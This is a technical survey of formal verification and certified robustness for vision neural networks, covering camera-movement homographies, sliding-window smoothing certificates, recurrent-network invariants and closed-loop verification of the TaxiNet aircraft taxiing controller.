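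When a camera turns, nearly every pixel changes, often by a large amount, but a single angle determines all the changes. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to verify image classifiers against such movements. A homography is the mapping between two views of the same flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway. Six numbers describe the camera's movement, three for rotation and three for position, and the experiments vary one of them at a time.

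Take a camera with a focal length of f pixels that turns sideways by an angle ψ (psi). A pixel at horizontal distance a from the image centre then shows the part of the original image at distance

f × (f sin ψ + a cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − a sin ψ)

With f = 100 and a turn of 5°, the centre pixel shows what was previously 8.7 pixels away. A pixel 50 pixels from the centre shows what was previously 61.4 pixels from it, a shift of 11.4 pixels. The turn therefore stretches the image as well as shifting it.

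The method turns this formula into limits on each pixel's brightness in four steps:

1. For a sample of angles, it calculates which point of the original image the pixel would show, and estimates the brightness there from the surrounding pixels.
2. It fits straight lines just below and just above the resulting curve of brightness against angle. With two line segments on each side, the bounds can follow a bend in the curve.
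3. It finds how far the curve might cross these lines between the sampled angles, and moves the lines outwards by that amount.
4. It passes the corrected lines for all the pixels to Venus, a verifier, which tries to prove that the label stays the same for every angle in the range.

The third step ensures that the bounds are sound. Suppose the lower line is too high by 0.03 at two angles 0.1° apart, and this error can change by at most 0.2 per degree. Between the two angles, the error is at most 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.04, so lowering the line by 0.04 is enough. If the possible error is too large, the method splits the interval and samples more angles.

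This step needs a Lipschitz constant only for a pixel's brightness as the camera moves, and Durand and colleagues derive it from the formula. The search over optical flow in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* needs one for the whole network. For ordinary image rotations of up to 5°, Durand and colleagues' program took 99 seconds on average to compute the bounds for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 910 seconds for the earlier method it builds on.

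They tested 100 images each of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs. The table shows the percentage of images for which they proved that the correct label never changed.

| Camera movement | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Tilt up or down, 0 to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Turn sideways, 0 to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
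| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The share of digits certified depends strongly on the range of movement. For sideways turns, it fell from 76% at 1° to 57% at 3°, 25% at 5° and zero at 10°. Ranges in metres are harder to interpret, because the effect of a one-metre movement depends on the assumed distance between the camera and the surface.

The table alone does not establish Durand and colleagues' conclusion that the networks can be highly vulnerable to camera movement. For a given angle, the bounds let each pixel take any value between its lower and upper lines, so Venus may find a counterexample that no real camera position would produce. Venus also ran out of time on 178 of the 600 traffic-sign problems. The percentages therefore give only the minimum share of images that are robust. Actual misclassified views would be stronger evidence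 of vulnerability.

The treatment of the image edges also affects the results. When a camera turns, it brings into view scenery that the original image does not contain. The main tests fill this gap with black. For CIFAR-10 and turns of up to 2.5°, filling it with a mirror image of the existing content instead raised the certified share from 34% to 42%. Neither method reproduces the scenery that a real camera would see.

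Durand and colleagues tested a network that reports whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They certified 16% of images for camera movements of up to 10 cm and 1% for rotations of up to 1°. At 30 frames a second, an aircraft approaching at 70 metres a second moves more than two metres between frames. A 10 cm certificate could allow for a small error in the camera's position, but it would not cover the aircraft's movement from one frame to the next.

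### Applying camera movement to a clip

Durand and colleagues verify one image at a time, but their approach could suit video. If a knock leaves a camera pointing slightly to one side, the same angle affects every frame of a clip. The bounds for all the frames would depend on that angle, so a verifier that keeps linear relations could use this shared dependence. Vibration would need separate angles for each frame, but even with six numbers per frame, a 30-frame clip would have only 180 independent quantities.

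Homographies could also help STBP with stickers that move between frames. For a flat sign beside the road, the camera's path determines where each part of the sign appears in every frame. A verifier could link perturbations across those positions instead of at fixed pixels. It would still have to allow for errors in the camera's path and changes in the light.

Both extensions would be slow with the current program. For the camera movements in the table, computing the pixel bounds took an average of 1,859 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a laptop. At that rate, computing the bounds for thirty frames of the same size would take more than 15 hours, before verification began. For changes in position, the method also assumes a nearly flat scene in which nothing hides anything else. Pure rotation does not need this assumption, because turning a camera about its centre does not change which objects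 hide others.

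## Streams with no fixed end: sliding windows and recurrent memory

A certificate from VideoStar or STBP covers one recorded clip and a fixed limit on the change to each pixel. A camera that runs all day keeps producing new, unverified clips. If the limit applies only to the average change per frame, an attacker can leave 99 frames untouched and change the hundredth by 100 times the limit, perhaps as a car approaches a stop sign. Because successive clips overlap, that frame is part of the input to 16 predictions if each clip has 16 frames and starts one frame after the last.

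In *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023) derived what was, to their knowledge, the first robustness certificate for models that process a stream through a sliding window. It guarantees a minimum average performance over the whole stream, whatever its length.

### An average budget and random noise

At each step the model uses the latest w inputs and gets a score from 0 to 1, for example 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The attacker knows the network completely and can change any input by any amount, as long as the average change per input is at most ε. The size of a change is its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

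The defence, called randomised smoothing, adds random noise to every value before the network processes it. The noise is drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma). If the attacker shifts a value by 0.1 while the noise typically shifts it by 1, the network receives almost the same mixture of inputs with or without the attack. For single images, smoothing usually means running the network on up to a million noisy copies and combining the results. Kumar and colleagues use one noisy copy per prediction, so the network runs no more often than before.

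Let ψ(d) (psi) be the most that a change of size d can alter the probability of any outcome once the noise is added. For bell-curve noise,

ψ(d) = erf(d / (2√2 × σ))

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. The certificate states that average performance falls by at most

w × ψ(ε)

The proof has four steps:

1. Turn an unaltered window into the altered one by swapping its inputs one at a time, which takes at most w swaps.
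2. Each swap moves the noise around a single input. Since the score is between 0 and 1, its expected value changes by at most ψ(d), where d is the change to that input.
3. Add up the losses over the whole stream. Each input belongs to at most w windows, so it contributes at most w × ψ(d) to the total.
4. The curve of ψ flattens as d grows, so the average of ψ(d) over all inputs is at most ψ of the average change, which is at most ψ(ε).

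The last step covers an attacker who saves the perturbation budget to make a larger change to a later frame. Doubling the change to one frame less than doubles the damage it can do, so the worst case for this bound is a budget spread evenly across frames.

With σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, ψ is about 0.04. With a window of 5, performance therefore falls by at most 0.20, so a model that is right 90% of the time with noise stays right at least 70% of the time under attack. The bound rises to 0.64 for a window of 16 and 1.2 for a window of 30, or one second of video. A bound of 1.2 proves nothing because performance cannot fall by more than 1.

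Increasing σ to 10 would lower the bound for 30 frames to 0.12. But the bound limits only the drop from the model's performance with noise, and heavy noise can already make that performance poor. Kumar and colleagues also note that they have not proved the bound is tight, so a model may lose much less than w × ψ(ε).

### Tests on speech and movement

The experiments covered two tasks, and the main tests for both used a window of two inputs. The first task was to detect the spoken digits zero to nine in a stream of background noise. Each input was a quarter of a second of sound, or 4,000 values. The second was to recognise six activities, such as walking and lying down, from motion sensors. Each input held five seconds of readings, 250 for each of six signals.

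The guaranteed accuracy is the accuracy with noise minus the largest possible fall. The formula gives these falls for the lowest and highest noise levels in each test:

| Task | Average change per input | Noise (σ) | Largest fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.1 | 0.1 | 77 points |
| Speech | 0.1 | 0.8 | 10 points |
| Activities | 1 | 4 | 20 points |
| Activities | 1 | 10 | 8 points |

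The signals in the activity test had a standard deviation of 1, and the noise was four to ten times as large. A network can probably tolerate this because it can average over hundreds of readings.

Kumar and colleagues also attacked the models. Their attacker looked for the smallest change to the newest input that would cause an error, and saved its budget if that change would exceed it. The smoothed models always performed better than guaranteed. The gap narrowed when the attacker could change the same input again in every window. This attack is stronger, but the same bound covers it. Smaller windows gave better certificates, as the formula predicts.

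### What would change with video

Neither task used video, and camera frames contain far more values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening a 224 × 224 colour frame by one step on a 256-level scale is a change of about 1.5. With σ = 1, ψ(1.5) is about 0.55, so the bound on the loss exceeds 1 for a window of two. Noise at σ = 1 is also as large as the whole range from black to white. For a 32 × 32 frame, the same brightening is a change of 0.22, and the loss is at most 0.43 for a window of five.

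Grouping frames into longer inputs, as in the sensor tests, reduces w but does not solve the problem. Two blocks of 15 frames cover the same second as a window of 30. If every frame changes by 0.1, each block changes by √15 × 0.1 = 0.39, and the bound is 0.31 instead of 1.2. But an attacker limited only to an average change of 0.1 per frame can concentrate a block's entire change in one frame. The block then changes by 1.5, and the bound is again above 1. Grouping would also limit the model to two predictions a second.

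### A good average can hide a long failure

A limit on the average loss does not restrict when the errors occur. With a window of 5, an average loss of 0.20 over an hour allows 12 minutes of consecutive errors, but a typical tracker drops an object after two seconds.

With σ = 1, a change of 4 can alter the probability of an outcome by up to 0.95. Changing every fifth frame by 4 puts an altered frame in every window and averages 0.8 per frame. An attacker limited to an average of 0.1 per frame could do this for an eighth of the time, or seven and a half minutes in an hour, by leaving the other frames unaltered. A particular network might withstand the attack, but the certificate does not rule it out, and the run of errors it allows grows with the length of the stream.

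The average is a sensible measure for a service such as content recommendation, one of the applications Kumar and colleagues mention, because one bad minute does little harm. But a braking system needs a guarantee at every moment, or at least a limit on consecutive failures.

### Models that remember the whole past

The sliding window limits the damage because an altered frame drops out of it after w predictions. Without a window, one early frame could influence everything that follows. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, studied this case for agents that learn by trial and error to collect rewards, for instance in video games. They too add noise to every observation, but the attacker has one budget B, which limits the L2 norm of all the changes in the game together. If the agent reaches a given score with probability p when nobody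 attacks, it still reaches that score under attack with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ (phi) gives the probability that a standard bell-curve value is below a given number.

The length of the game does not appear in the formula, but a longer game gives an attacker more frames to alter. Suppose that p is 95%, σ is 1 and the attacker can change each frame by 0.1. After t frames, B = 0.1 × √t:

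| Frames | Time at 30 frames a second | B | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 seconds | 1.0 | 74% |
| 900 | 30 seconds | 3.0 | 9% |
| 1,800 | 1 minute | 4.2 | 0.5% |

No proof can improve this bound without further assumptions. Kumar, Levine and Feizi construct a game in which a single value in the first observation determines the result, and an attacker who uses the entire budget on that value reduces the probability to exactly the bound. A model with unlimited memory could depend on its first observation in the same way.

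Two of their test games used 84 × 84 greyscale frames, which makes these experiments closer to video than the speech and motion tests. For one round of Pong, typically about 100 steps, the guaranteed performance of the smoothed agent was higher than the actual performance of an undefended agent under attack. They report that for a full game, the certificates "do not scale with the length of the game". In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) certify individual actions and a minimum total reward, but again only over a limited number of steps.

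The formula is more useful for a stream when the model has a window and every frame has its own limit, because each window can then be treated as a short game. With 30 frames and a limit of 0.1 per frame, B is √30 × 0.1 = 0.55, and a prediction that is right 95% of the time with noise stays right at least 86% of the time. This guarantee holds at every moment of an endless stream, whereas w × ψ(ε) gave no guarantee for the same window.

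It also limits the chance of a long run of errors. The system generates the noise itself, so windows that share no frames have independent noise. Sixty predictions in a row include two such windows, so the chance that all 60 are wrong is at most 0.14², or about 2%. With a window of 5 frames, they include 12 such windows, and the chance is below one in a trillion.

In exchange, the guarantee no longer covers an attacker who holds back at first to make one large change later. It also requires the noisy model to be right at least 95% of the time on every window, including those in fog or low sun, not just on average.

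### Unrolling a recurrent network

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state instead of a window, and the simplest way to verify one is to unroll it. The verifier makes one copy of the network for each frame and connects each copy's hidden state to the next, producing an ordinary network without memory. It can then apply any existing method for such networks.

Unrolling a recurrent network with n memory units over t steps adds (t − 1) × n neurons (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020, *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*). With 100 units and a minute of video at 30 frames per second, that adds about 180,000 neurons. In the worst case, the time needed for an exact proof grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) timed an unrolling tool on a small network that lands a simulated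 spacecraft. The tool took about 23 seconds to check one step and more than two hours to check five, and it timed out at six. Their own method checked ten steps in seven to nine minutes.

Bounds that take less computation tend to become looser with every step. Hosseini and colleagues give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and an output that is always zero. Interval bounds put the output's upper limit at 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, so after a minute of video at 30 frames per second the limit would be 1,800. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) reduces this build-up by splitting the problem into cases, but only at the time steps that matter most to the result.

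A proof about an unrolled network covers only the time steps that were unrolled. NNV3 is also limited to a maximum sequence length, even though Tumlin and colleagues extended it from one fixed length to a range of lengths.

### An invariant for one neuron

An inductive invariant is a statement about the hidden state that is true at the start and remains true after any further step. Proving those two facts covers every step without making any copies. Jacoby and colleagues illustrate the idea with a neuron that adds each input to its memory and applies a ReLU:

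new memory = max(0, old memory + input), with inputs from −3 to 3

Their invariant is that the memory before frame t is at most 3 × (t − 1).

- **Start:** before frame 1 the memory is 0, and 3 × 0 = 0.
- **Step:** if the memory before frame t is at most 3 × (t − 1), adding at most 3 gives at most 3 × t, which is the limit before frame t + 1.

After five frames the memory is therefore at most 15 and cannot have reached 16. But the limit keeps rising, to 5,400 after a minute. A better invariant could not lower it, because an input of 3 in every frame pushes the memory that high.

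A neuron that gradually forgets is different. Let

new memory = 0.9 × old memory + input

Suppose the input is 1 whenever a car is in view, and an attacker can change it by up to 0.1 in every frame. The invariant is that the altered and unaltered memories never differ by more than 1. The gap starts at 0, and if it is at most 1, the next gap is at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1, so the invariant holds for every frame of an endless stream.

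With the car in view, the unaltered memory settles at 10, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. If the network reports a car whenever the memory is above 5, this attacker can never make it stop reporting the car once the memory has settled. The neuron also masks missed detections, because the memory stays above 5 for six frames after the input falls to 0.

### Finding invariants automatically

For a single memory unit, Jacoby and colleagues look for an invariant that sets an upper limit of the form α × (t − 1), and they adjust α by trial and error. If the verifier cannot prove the invariant, the limit is too tight and α must increase. If the invariant holds but does not imply the required property, α must decrease. With several memory units, loosening one limit can invalidate another, so an optimisation program chooses them together.

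The method was tested on six speaker-recognition networks, each with about 220 neurons and two to eight memory units per recurrent layer. It proved 1,919 of 2,850 robustness properties (67%), with a median time of 5.4 seconds, and returned "unknown" for the rest. On a smaller network, it checked a property over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while an unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours.

At 30 frames a second, 180 steps are six seconds of video. The user still has to choose a maximum number of steps, and the method proved fewer properties as that number grew. The limits it sets on the values rise steadily with time, but the real values usually do not.

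Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants that hold over unlimited time. One of their procedures starts with the possible initial states and keeps adding the states that can follow, until a step adds nothing new. If every state in the resulting set is safe, the system is safe forever. They prove that no algorithm can settle every such problem, so the search sometimes ends without an answer.

One of their recurrent networks balances a pole on a moving cart. For a network with two layers of 16 neurons, they proved in 5 to 12 seconds that the pole always stays within the required angle. For a network with a single layer of 32 neurons, two of the four checks reached the 10,000-second time limit. The networks received only the cart's position and the pole's angle at each step, while a camera would supply thousands of values. The proofs also apply to a simplified version of the physics.

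### Memory that intervals can follow

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, examine which kinds of recurrent memory allow useful interval bounds over inputs of any length. The forgetting neuron is the favourable case. Several recent designs, including one called Mamba, consist largely of such neurons, but they compute the forgetting factor from the input, so an attacker can influence it too. If the factor lies between 0.88 and 0.92 and the input between 0.9 and 1.1, the formula that Xie and Alanwar use gives

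centre = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

radius = (0.02 × 10 + 0.1) / (1 − 0.92) = 3.75

Once the memory is between 6.25 and 13.75, it stays there, and the network keeps reporting the car. The true lower limit is 7.5, so the bound of 6.25 is somewhat loose, but it does not get worse with time.

Interval bounds can fail when each step mixes the memory values. Suppose that each step rotates a pair of values by 45° and shrinks them by 15%. Any disturbance dies out, but intervals can only describe an upright box, and the box needed to contain a square rotated by 45° is about 1.41 times as wide as the square. The box therefore grows by a factor of 0.85 × 1.41 ≈ 1.2 at every step. After 30 steps it is more than 200 times its original width, and it keeps growing, so it never gives a fixed limit on the memory values.

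Trained LSTMs, the type of recurrent network in Wu and Kwiatkowska's video classifier, have a related problem. Xie and Alanwar altered one word in a text and measured how large a change they could certify. When the word was 128 or more positions before the end, intervals could not certify even a tiny change for any text. More detailed shapes worked over longer distances but needed much more computation.

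Training and testing on short clips can also miss errors that build up slowly in a network's memory. If a neuron keeps 99.99% of its memory at each step and adds 0.01% of the input, a constant disturbance reaches only 5% of its eventual effect after 512 steps. Xie and Alanwar show that training for robustness on finite inputs can therefore favor slower memory, which improves results on short inputs but leaves the long-run error just as large.

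They address this by including the unlimited case in training. On film reviews, small networks trained this way were right 83.7% of the time. For 72.2% of the reviews, a proof showed that replacing words with synonyms could not change the result, however many times a stretch of neutral text was repeated before the review. The closest equivalent for a camera would be a view that keeps repeating, with different disturbances each time. The proof would not cover a new scene. The guarantee also weakened the networks' memory. When 4,096 words of neutral text followed a review, the networks retained no detectable trace of the review.

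## Taxiing an aircraft by camera: when each frame depends on the last decision

In a closed loop, even a network without memory influences its later inputs, because its output moves the camera. The usual research example is TaxiNet, a family of networks that help keep an aircraft on the centreline of a runway or taxiway. From each image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline (its offset) and the angle between its direction and the centreline (its heading error). *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes the original version as part of an experimental Boeing system.

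Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a small version in a flight simulator. A camera on the right wing of a Cessna films the runway while the aircraft taxis at 5 metres a second. If the network estimates an offset of p metres and a heading error of θ degrees, with right counted as positive, the controller sets the steering angle to

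φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ degrees.

When the aircraft seems to be 2 metres right of the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the controller steers about 1.5° to the left. Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft moves towards the centre and never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline.

### Why a recorded video cannot settle safety

Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline, but glare makes the network report an offset of 2 metres to the right. If the controller updates the steering once a second, the aircraft turns about 1.5° to the left before the next decision. It then drifts left at 5 × sin 1.5° ≈ 0.13 metres a second. From then on, the camera films the runway from a slightly different position and angle, and a recording of the original run contains no frames from that viewpoint.

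Proving local robustness for every recorded frame would not fill this gap, because a small change in viewpoint can turn a pixel at the edge of a painted line from white to black, which is far outside the usual perturbation set. A verifier therefore needs a camera model that determines which images could appear at any position and heading.

### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from the training images. Their generator takes the aircraft's offset and heading, plus two extra numbers, called latent variables, that represent other causes of variation, such as the aircraft's position relative to the dashes of the centreline. It outputs a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels, the size the controller uses.

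The training set contained 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of runway. Because most verifiers could not handle the original generator's design, Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network to imitate it. They then connected this network's output to TaxiNet's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixel values, which makes the following procedure feasible:

1. Divide the possible offsets and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. Each cell covers about 17 centimetres of offset and 0.47° of heading.
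2. For each cell, compute the lowest and highest steering angles over all its states and all latent values.
3. Use the equations of motion to bound the next offset and heading, and mark every cell that these bounds touch.
4. Follow the links between cells. A starting cell is safe if no chain of links leads off the runway.

The proof covers nearly all starting positions on the runway as long as the heading error is reasonably small. In the unresolved cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has too little room to turn back. For aircraft that start within 10 metres of the centreline and 10° of the right heading, the set of reachable cells shrinks to a small region near the centre and stops changing after 16 seconds. Like an invariant for a recurrent network, this final set covers every later frame, so the guarantee has no time limit.

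The verifier also lets the latent variables take new values at every decision, so the guarantee covers a long run of errors in the same direction, as long as the generator can produce the images that cause them.

### How enclosures grow, and what joint analysis changes

The third step of the procedure loses information. Suppose that an aircraft is 1 to 2 metres right of the centreline and that each decision removes half the offset. The true range after one decision is 0.5 to 1 metre. A verifier that bounds the correction separately knows only that it is between 0.5 and 1 metre. It must allow for the largest correction at the smallest offset and the smallest correction at the largest offset:

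1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

The enclosure is now 1.5 metres wide, although the true range is only 0.5 metres. After another decision, the enclosure extends from −0.75 to 1.5 metres. Rounding outwards to whole cells adds more width each time.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) addresses both problems with composition and unrolling. Composition analyses the generator, controller and equations of motion together, so each correction stays matched to its offset. Unrolling copies this loop for several decisions and rounds to cells only at the end. For one starting cell in the taxiing problem, Katz and colleagues' method marked 55 cells as reachable after two decisions. Composition reduced this to 40, and unrolling two decisions reduced it to 25. The final set near the centreline shrank from 661 cells to 383 with composition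 and 240 with unrolling.

The benefit was greater in a second problem, in which a car must brake for a stationary vehicle. The controller makes 20 decisions a second, and each cell covers 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres a second of speed. A car in the slowest cells moves at most 1.5 centimetres between decisions. If it starts near the edge of a cell, it can cross into the next one, and the verifier then treats it as if it could be anywhere in that cell. In the verifier's calculation, the car can therefore get 0.6 metres closer at every decision, which is equivalent to 12 metres a second.

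When they analyzed one decision at a time, Cai and colleagues could not prove any of the 10,000 cells safe. Analyzing two decisions together proved 384 cells safe, and analyzing three proved 2,669. Simulations found crashes from another 3,463 cells, leaving 3,868 unresolved. Reducing the controller to five decisions a second left only 3.5% unresolved, because the car moved further between roundings. But it also increased the number of cells with crashes by 4.4%, making the system slightly less safe.

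Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) have since resolved the entire braking problem at 20 decisions a second in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found crashes from the other 3,464. Joint analysis of several decisions settled only three cells, and they have not determined why it contributed so little. One possible reason is that following each starting cell separately, instead of rounding to the grid after every decision, already avoids much of the error that joint analysis reduces. Backward analysis, which works out the states from which a crash could follow, settled 3,774 cells. The whole calculation took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor, although the system has only two state variables and a 32 × 32 greyscale image.

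### Error rates in place of the camera and network

Păsăreanu and colleagues measured how often TaxiNet produces each output on 11,108 test images supplied by Boeing. Their model replaces both the camera and the network with these probabilities, so it contains no images. It divides the aircraft's offset into five zones (far left, left, centre, right and far right) and its heading into three (left, straight and right). When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, for instance, TaxiNet's output was "straight" for 67.5% of images, "left" for 30.4% and "right" for 2.1%.

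PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, combines these rates with simple rules for steering and movement to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The time this takes does not depend on the size of the network. Without allowing for uncertainty in the measured rates, the longest analysis took less than 0.1 seconds. With that uncertainty included, the analysis could not get beyond the first few decisions in two hours.

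Their rules show how the aircraft can recover from one wrong estimate but not from several in a row. In this example, the aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead, and TaxiNet wrongly reports that it is pointing left.

| Decision | If the later estimates are correct | If the errors repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers right. The aircraft is now right of centre, pointing right. | The same |
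| 2 | Steers left. The aircraft is right of centre, pointing straight. | TaxiNet reports "centre, straight". The aircraft continues to the far right. |
| 3 | Steers left. The aircraft is in the centre, pointing left. | TaxiNet reports "centre, straight" again. The aircraft leaves the taxiway. |
| 4 | Steers right. The aircraft is in the centre, pointing straight. | |

In the measured data, the probabilities of the three steering mistakes in the right-hand column are about 27%, 20% and 17%, counting every wrong estimate that leads to the same steering. If the errors are independent once the aircraft's position and heading are known, the aircraft leaves on the right within three decisions with a probability of

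0.27 × 0.20 × 0.17 ≈ 0.9%.

Leaving on the left within three decisions is more than 100 times less likely, because TaxiNet rarely fails to detect that the aircraft is pointing left. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain the difference.

But if the same condition, such as a shadow across the taxiway, can cause all three mistakes, the probability could be as high as 17%, the lowest of the three rates. As with groups of frames in a detector, the individual error rates do not determine which figure is right.

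The model's coarse zones may exaggerate the effect of a steady error. Under Katz and colleagues' steering law, a network that always estimated the aircraft's position as 3 metres too far left would make it settle 3 metres right of the centreline, still on the runway. The aircraft would leave the runway only if the error grew as it moved away from the centreline, for example because the network was following the wrong line.

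### Run-time guards

A run-time guard checks each output before the controller uses it. Păsăreanu and colleagues searched TaxiNet's internal values for patterns associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5°. When an image produces one of these patterns, the system discards the image and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, it aborts.

The guard accepted 82.1% of the test images. On these, TaxiNet chose the correct heading zone 76.0% of the time, compared with 70.0% on all images, and the correct offset zone 65.8% of the time, compared with 62.4%. These gains are modest, but their effects multiply along a sequence. The probabilities of the three mistakes in the example fall to about 24%, 15% and 11%, which reduces the risk of leaving on the right from 0.9% to 0.4%.

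Taking another image after a rejection also relies on rejections being independent. With a rejection rate of 17.9%, the chance of ten independent rejections in a row is about three in 100 million. If one rejection in 100 had a lasting cause, such as low sun, the chance of ten in a row would rise to about 0.2% at each decision. Such a run is mainly an inconvenience for a slow aircraft that can stop safely.

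A guard that flags large estimation errors may also flag the wrong images, because an error of 2 metres matters much more near the edge of the runway than at the centre. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) trained a failure detector for TaxiNet on images that lead the aircraft off the runway, and found that the size of the prediction error predicted these failures poorly.

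Later guards also act on the steering. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction to replace a network's single answer with a set of plausible ones, and applies this method to a taxiing model with 15 states. *GUARDIAN* (2026) is a safety filter for systems under attack. In one of its simulations without the filter, changing each pixel value by at most 0.021 made the aircraft break its safety limit.

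### Does the generator cover real images?

Katz and colleagues' proof applies to the images that their generator can produce. To test the generator's coverage, they used a verifier to find the generated image closest to each training image. They measured closeness by Euclidean distance, where changing one pixel from white to black counts as 1. The test showed that an alternative generator missed large parts of the centreline dashes.

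The test uses the training images, so it does not measure how well the generator covers new ones. Also, if the closest generated image differs from the real one, the proof does not strictly cover the real image. A verifier could close this gap by also allowing small pixel changes around every generated image. Katz and colleagues leave this extension, which would add as many as 128 independent inputs, to future work.

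They also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the limits. This excludes 36% of the original latent values. Their coverage measure hardly changed, but because the latent variables have no physical meaning, nobody can tell which lighting or runway conditions the remaining range represents.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove the latent variables, so that each state produces exactly one image. On four other control problems, their bounds on how safely the system behaves were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. Some of that improvement comes from covering fewer conditions, because a generator with one image per state cannot represent a change in the light.

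Akinwande and colleagues instead use latent variables that correspond to physical quantities such as lighting. Their generators also reproduce images more accurately. On taxiing images held out of training, the typical error per pixel was 0.032 for their best generator and 0.041 for the simplified one from Katz and colleagues. Over 128 pixels, these errors amount to distances of about 0.36 and 0.46. But a low average error does not prove that a generator covers every real image. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee links their generator to the camera, and they too used only simulated images.

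### Are errors independent once the position is known?

*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) provides evidence against independence. Chakraborty and Bansal ran a larger version of TaxiNet on simulator images from about a million combinations of offset, heading and distance along the runway. They then used its steering decisions to calculate which starting states lead off the runway. The calculation is approximate between the sampled states, so it finds failures but does not prove safety.

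In the morning, about 110 metres along the runway, the network mistook a marking at the side for the centreline and steered towards it until the aircraft left the runway. The marking stayed in view from frame to frame, so the errors repeated on the same side. The aircraft taxied successfully when Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the images, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to see. From another starting position, at 190 metres, they found that the aircraft succeeded in the morning but failed at night, because the network could not detect the centreline properly.

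These results do not contradict the proof by Katz and colleagues, who studied a different network. But they trained their generator on images from a stretch that began about 300 metres along the runway. If both groups measured from the same end, none of those images included this marking.

The results are a more direct problem for the probabilistic model, whose state includes the aircraft's offset and heading but not its distance along the taxiway or the time of day. The model therefore uses the same error rates beside a confusing marking as elsewhere, and it draws each new error without accounting for whether the aircraft is still beside that marking.

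Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measured the effect of lighting by dividing Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading zone correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They then calculated the risk of straying too far from the centreline over 40 decisions, for an aircraft that starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%:

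| Lighting | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Bright for 20 decisions, then dark for 20 | 32.3% |
| Drawn at random for every decision | 30.7% |

The last row shows the original method, which pools all the images. It overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by nearly half. Using a separate model for each kind of lighting removes this source of dependence, but a side marking could still cause repeated errors in bright light.

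Error rates can also vary within a single cell of the model. Suppose a network fails on 5% of images at one end of a cell and 25% at the other. Test images spread evenly across the cell might give an average of 15%, but the network will fail more often than that if the aircraft stays near the worse end. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) replace each rate with a range that allows for both this variation and the limited number of test images. They prove that, with high probability, the resulting model does not understate the risk.

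Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, use data from a new environment to calculate how likely it is that the true rates there still fall within the ranges. However, their model draws the environmental conditions afresh at every time step, so it cannot directly represent a lasting shadow or a dark evening. Ranges wide enough to include the rates for both bright and dark images would cover a long dark stretch, but the calculated risk would then be at least as high as if it were always dark.
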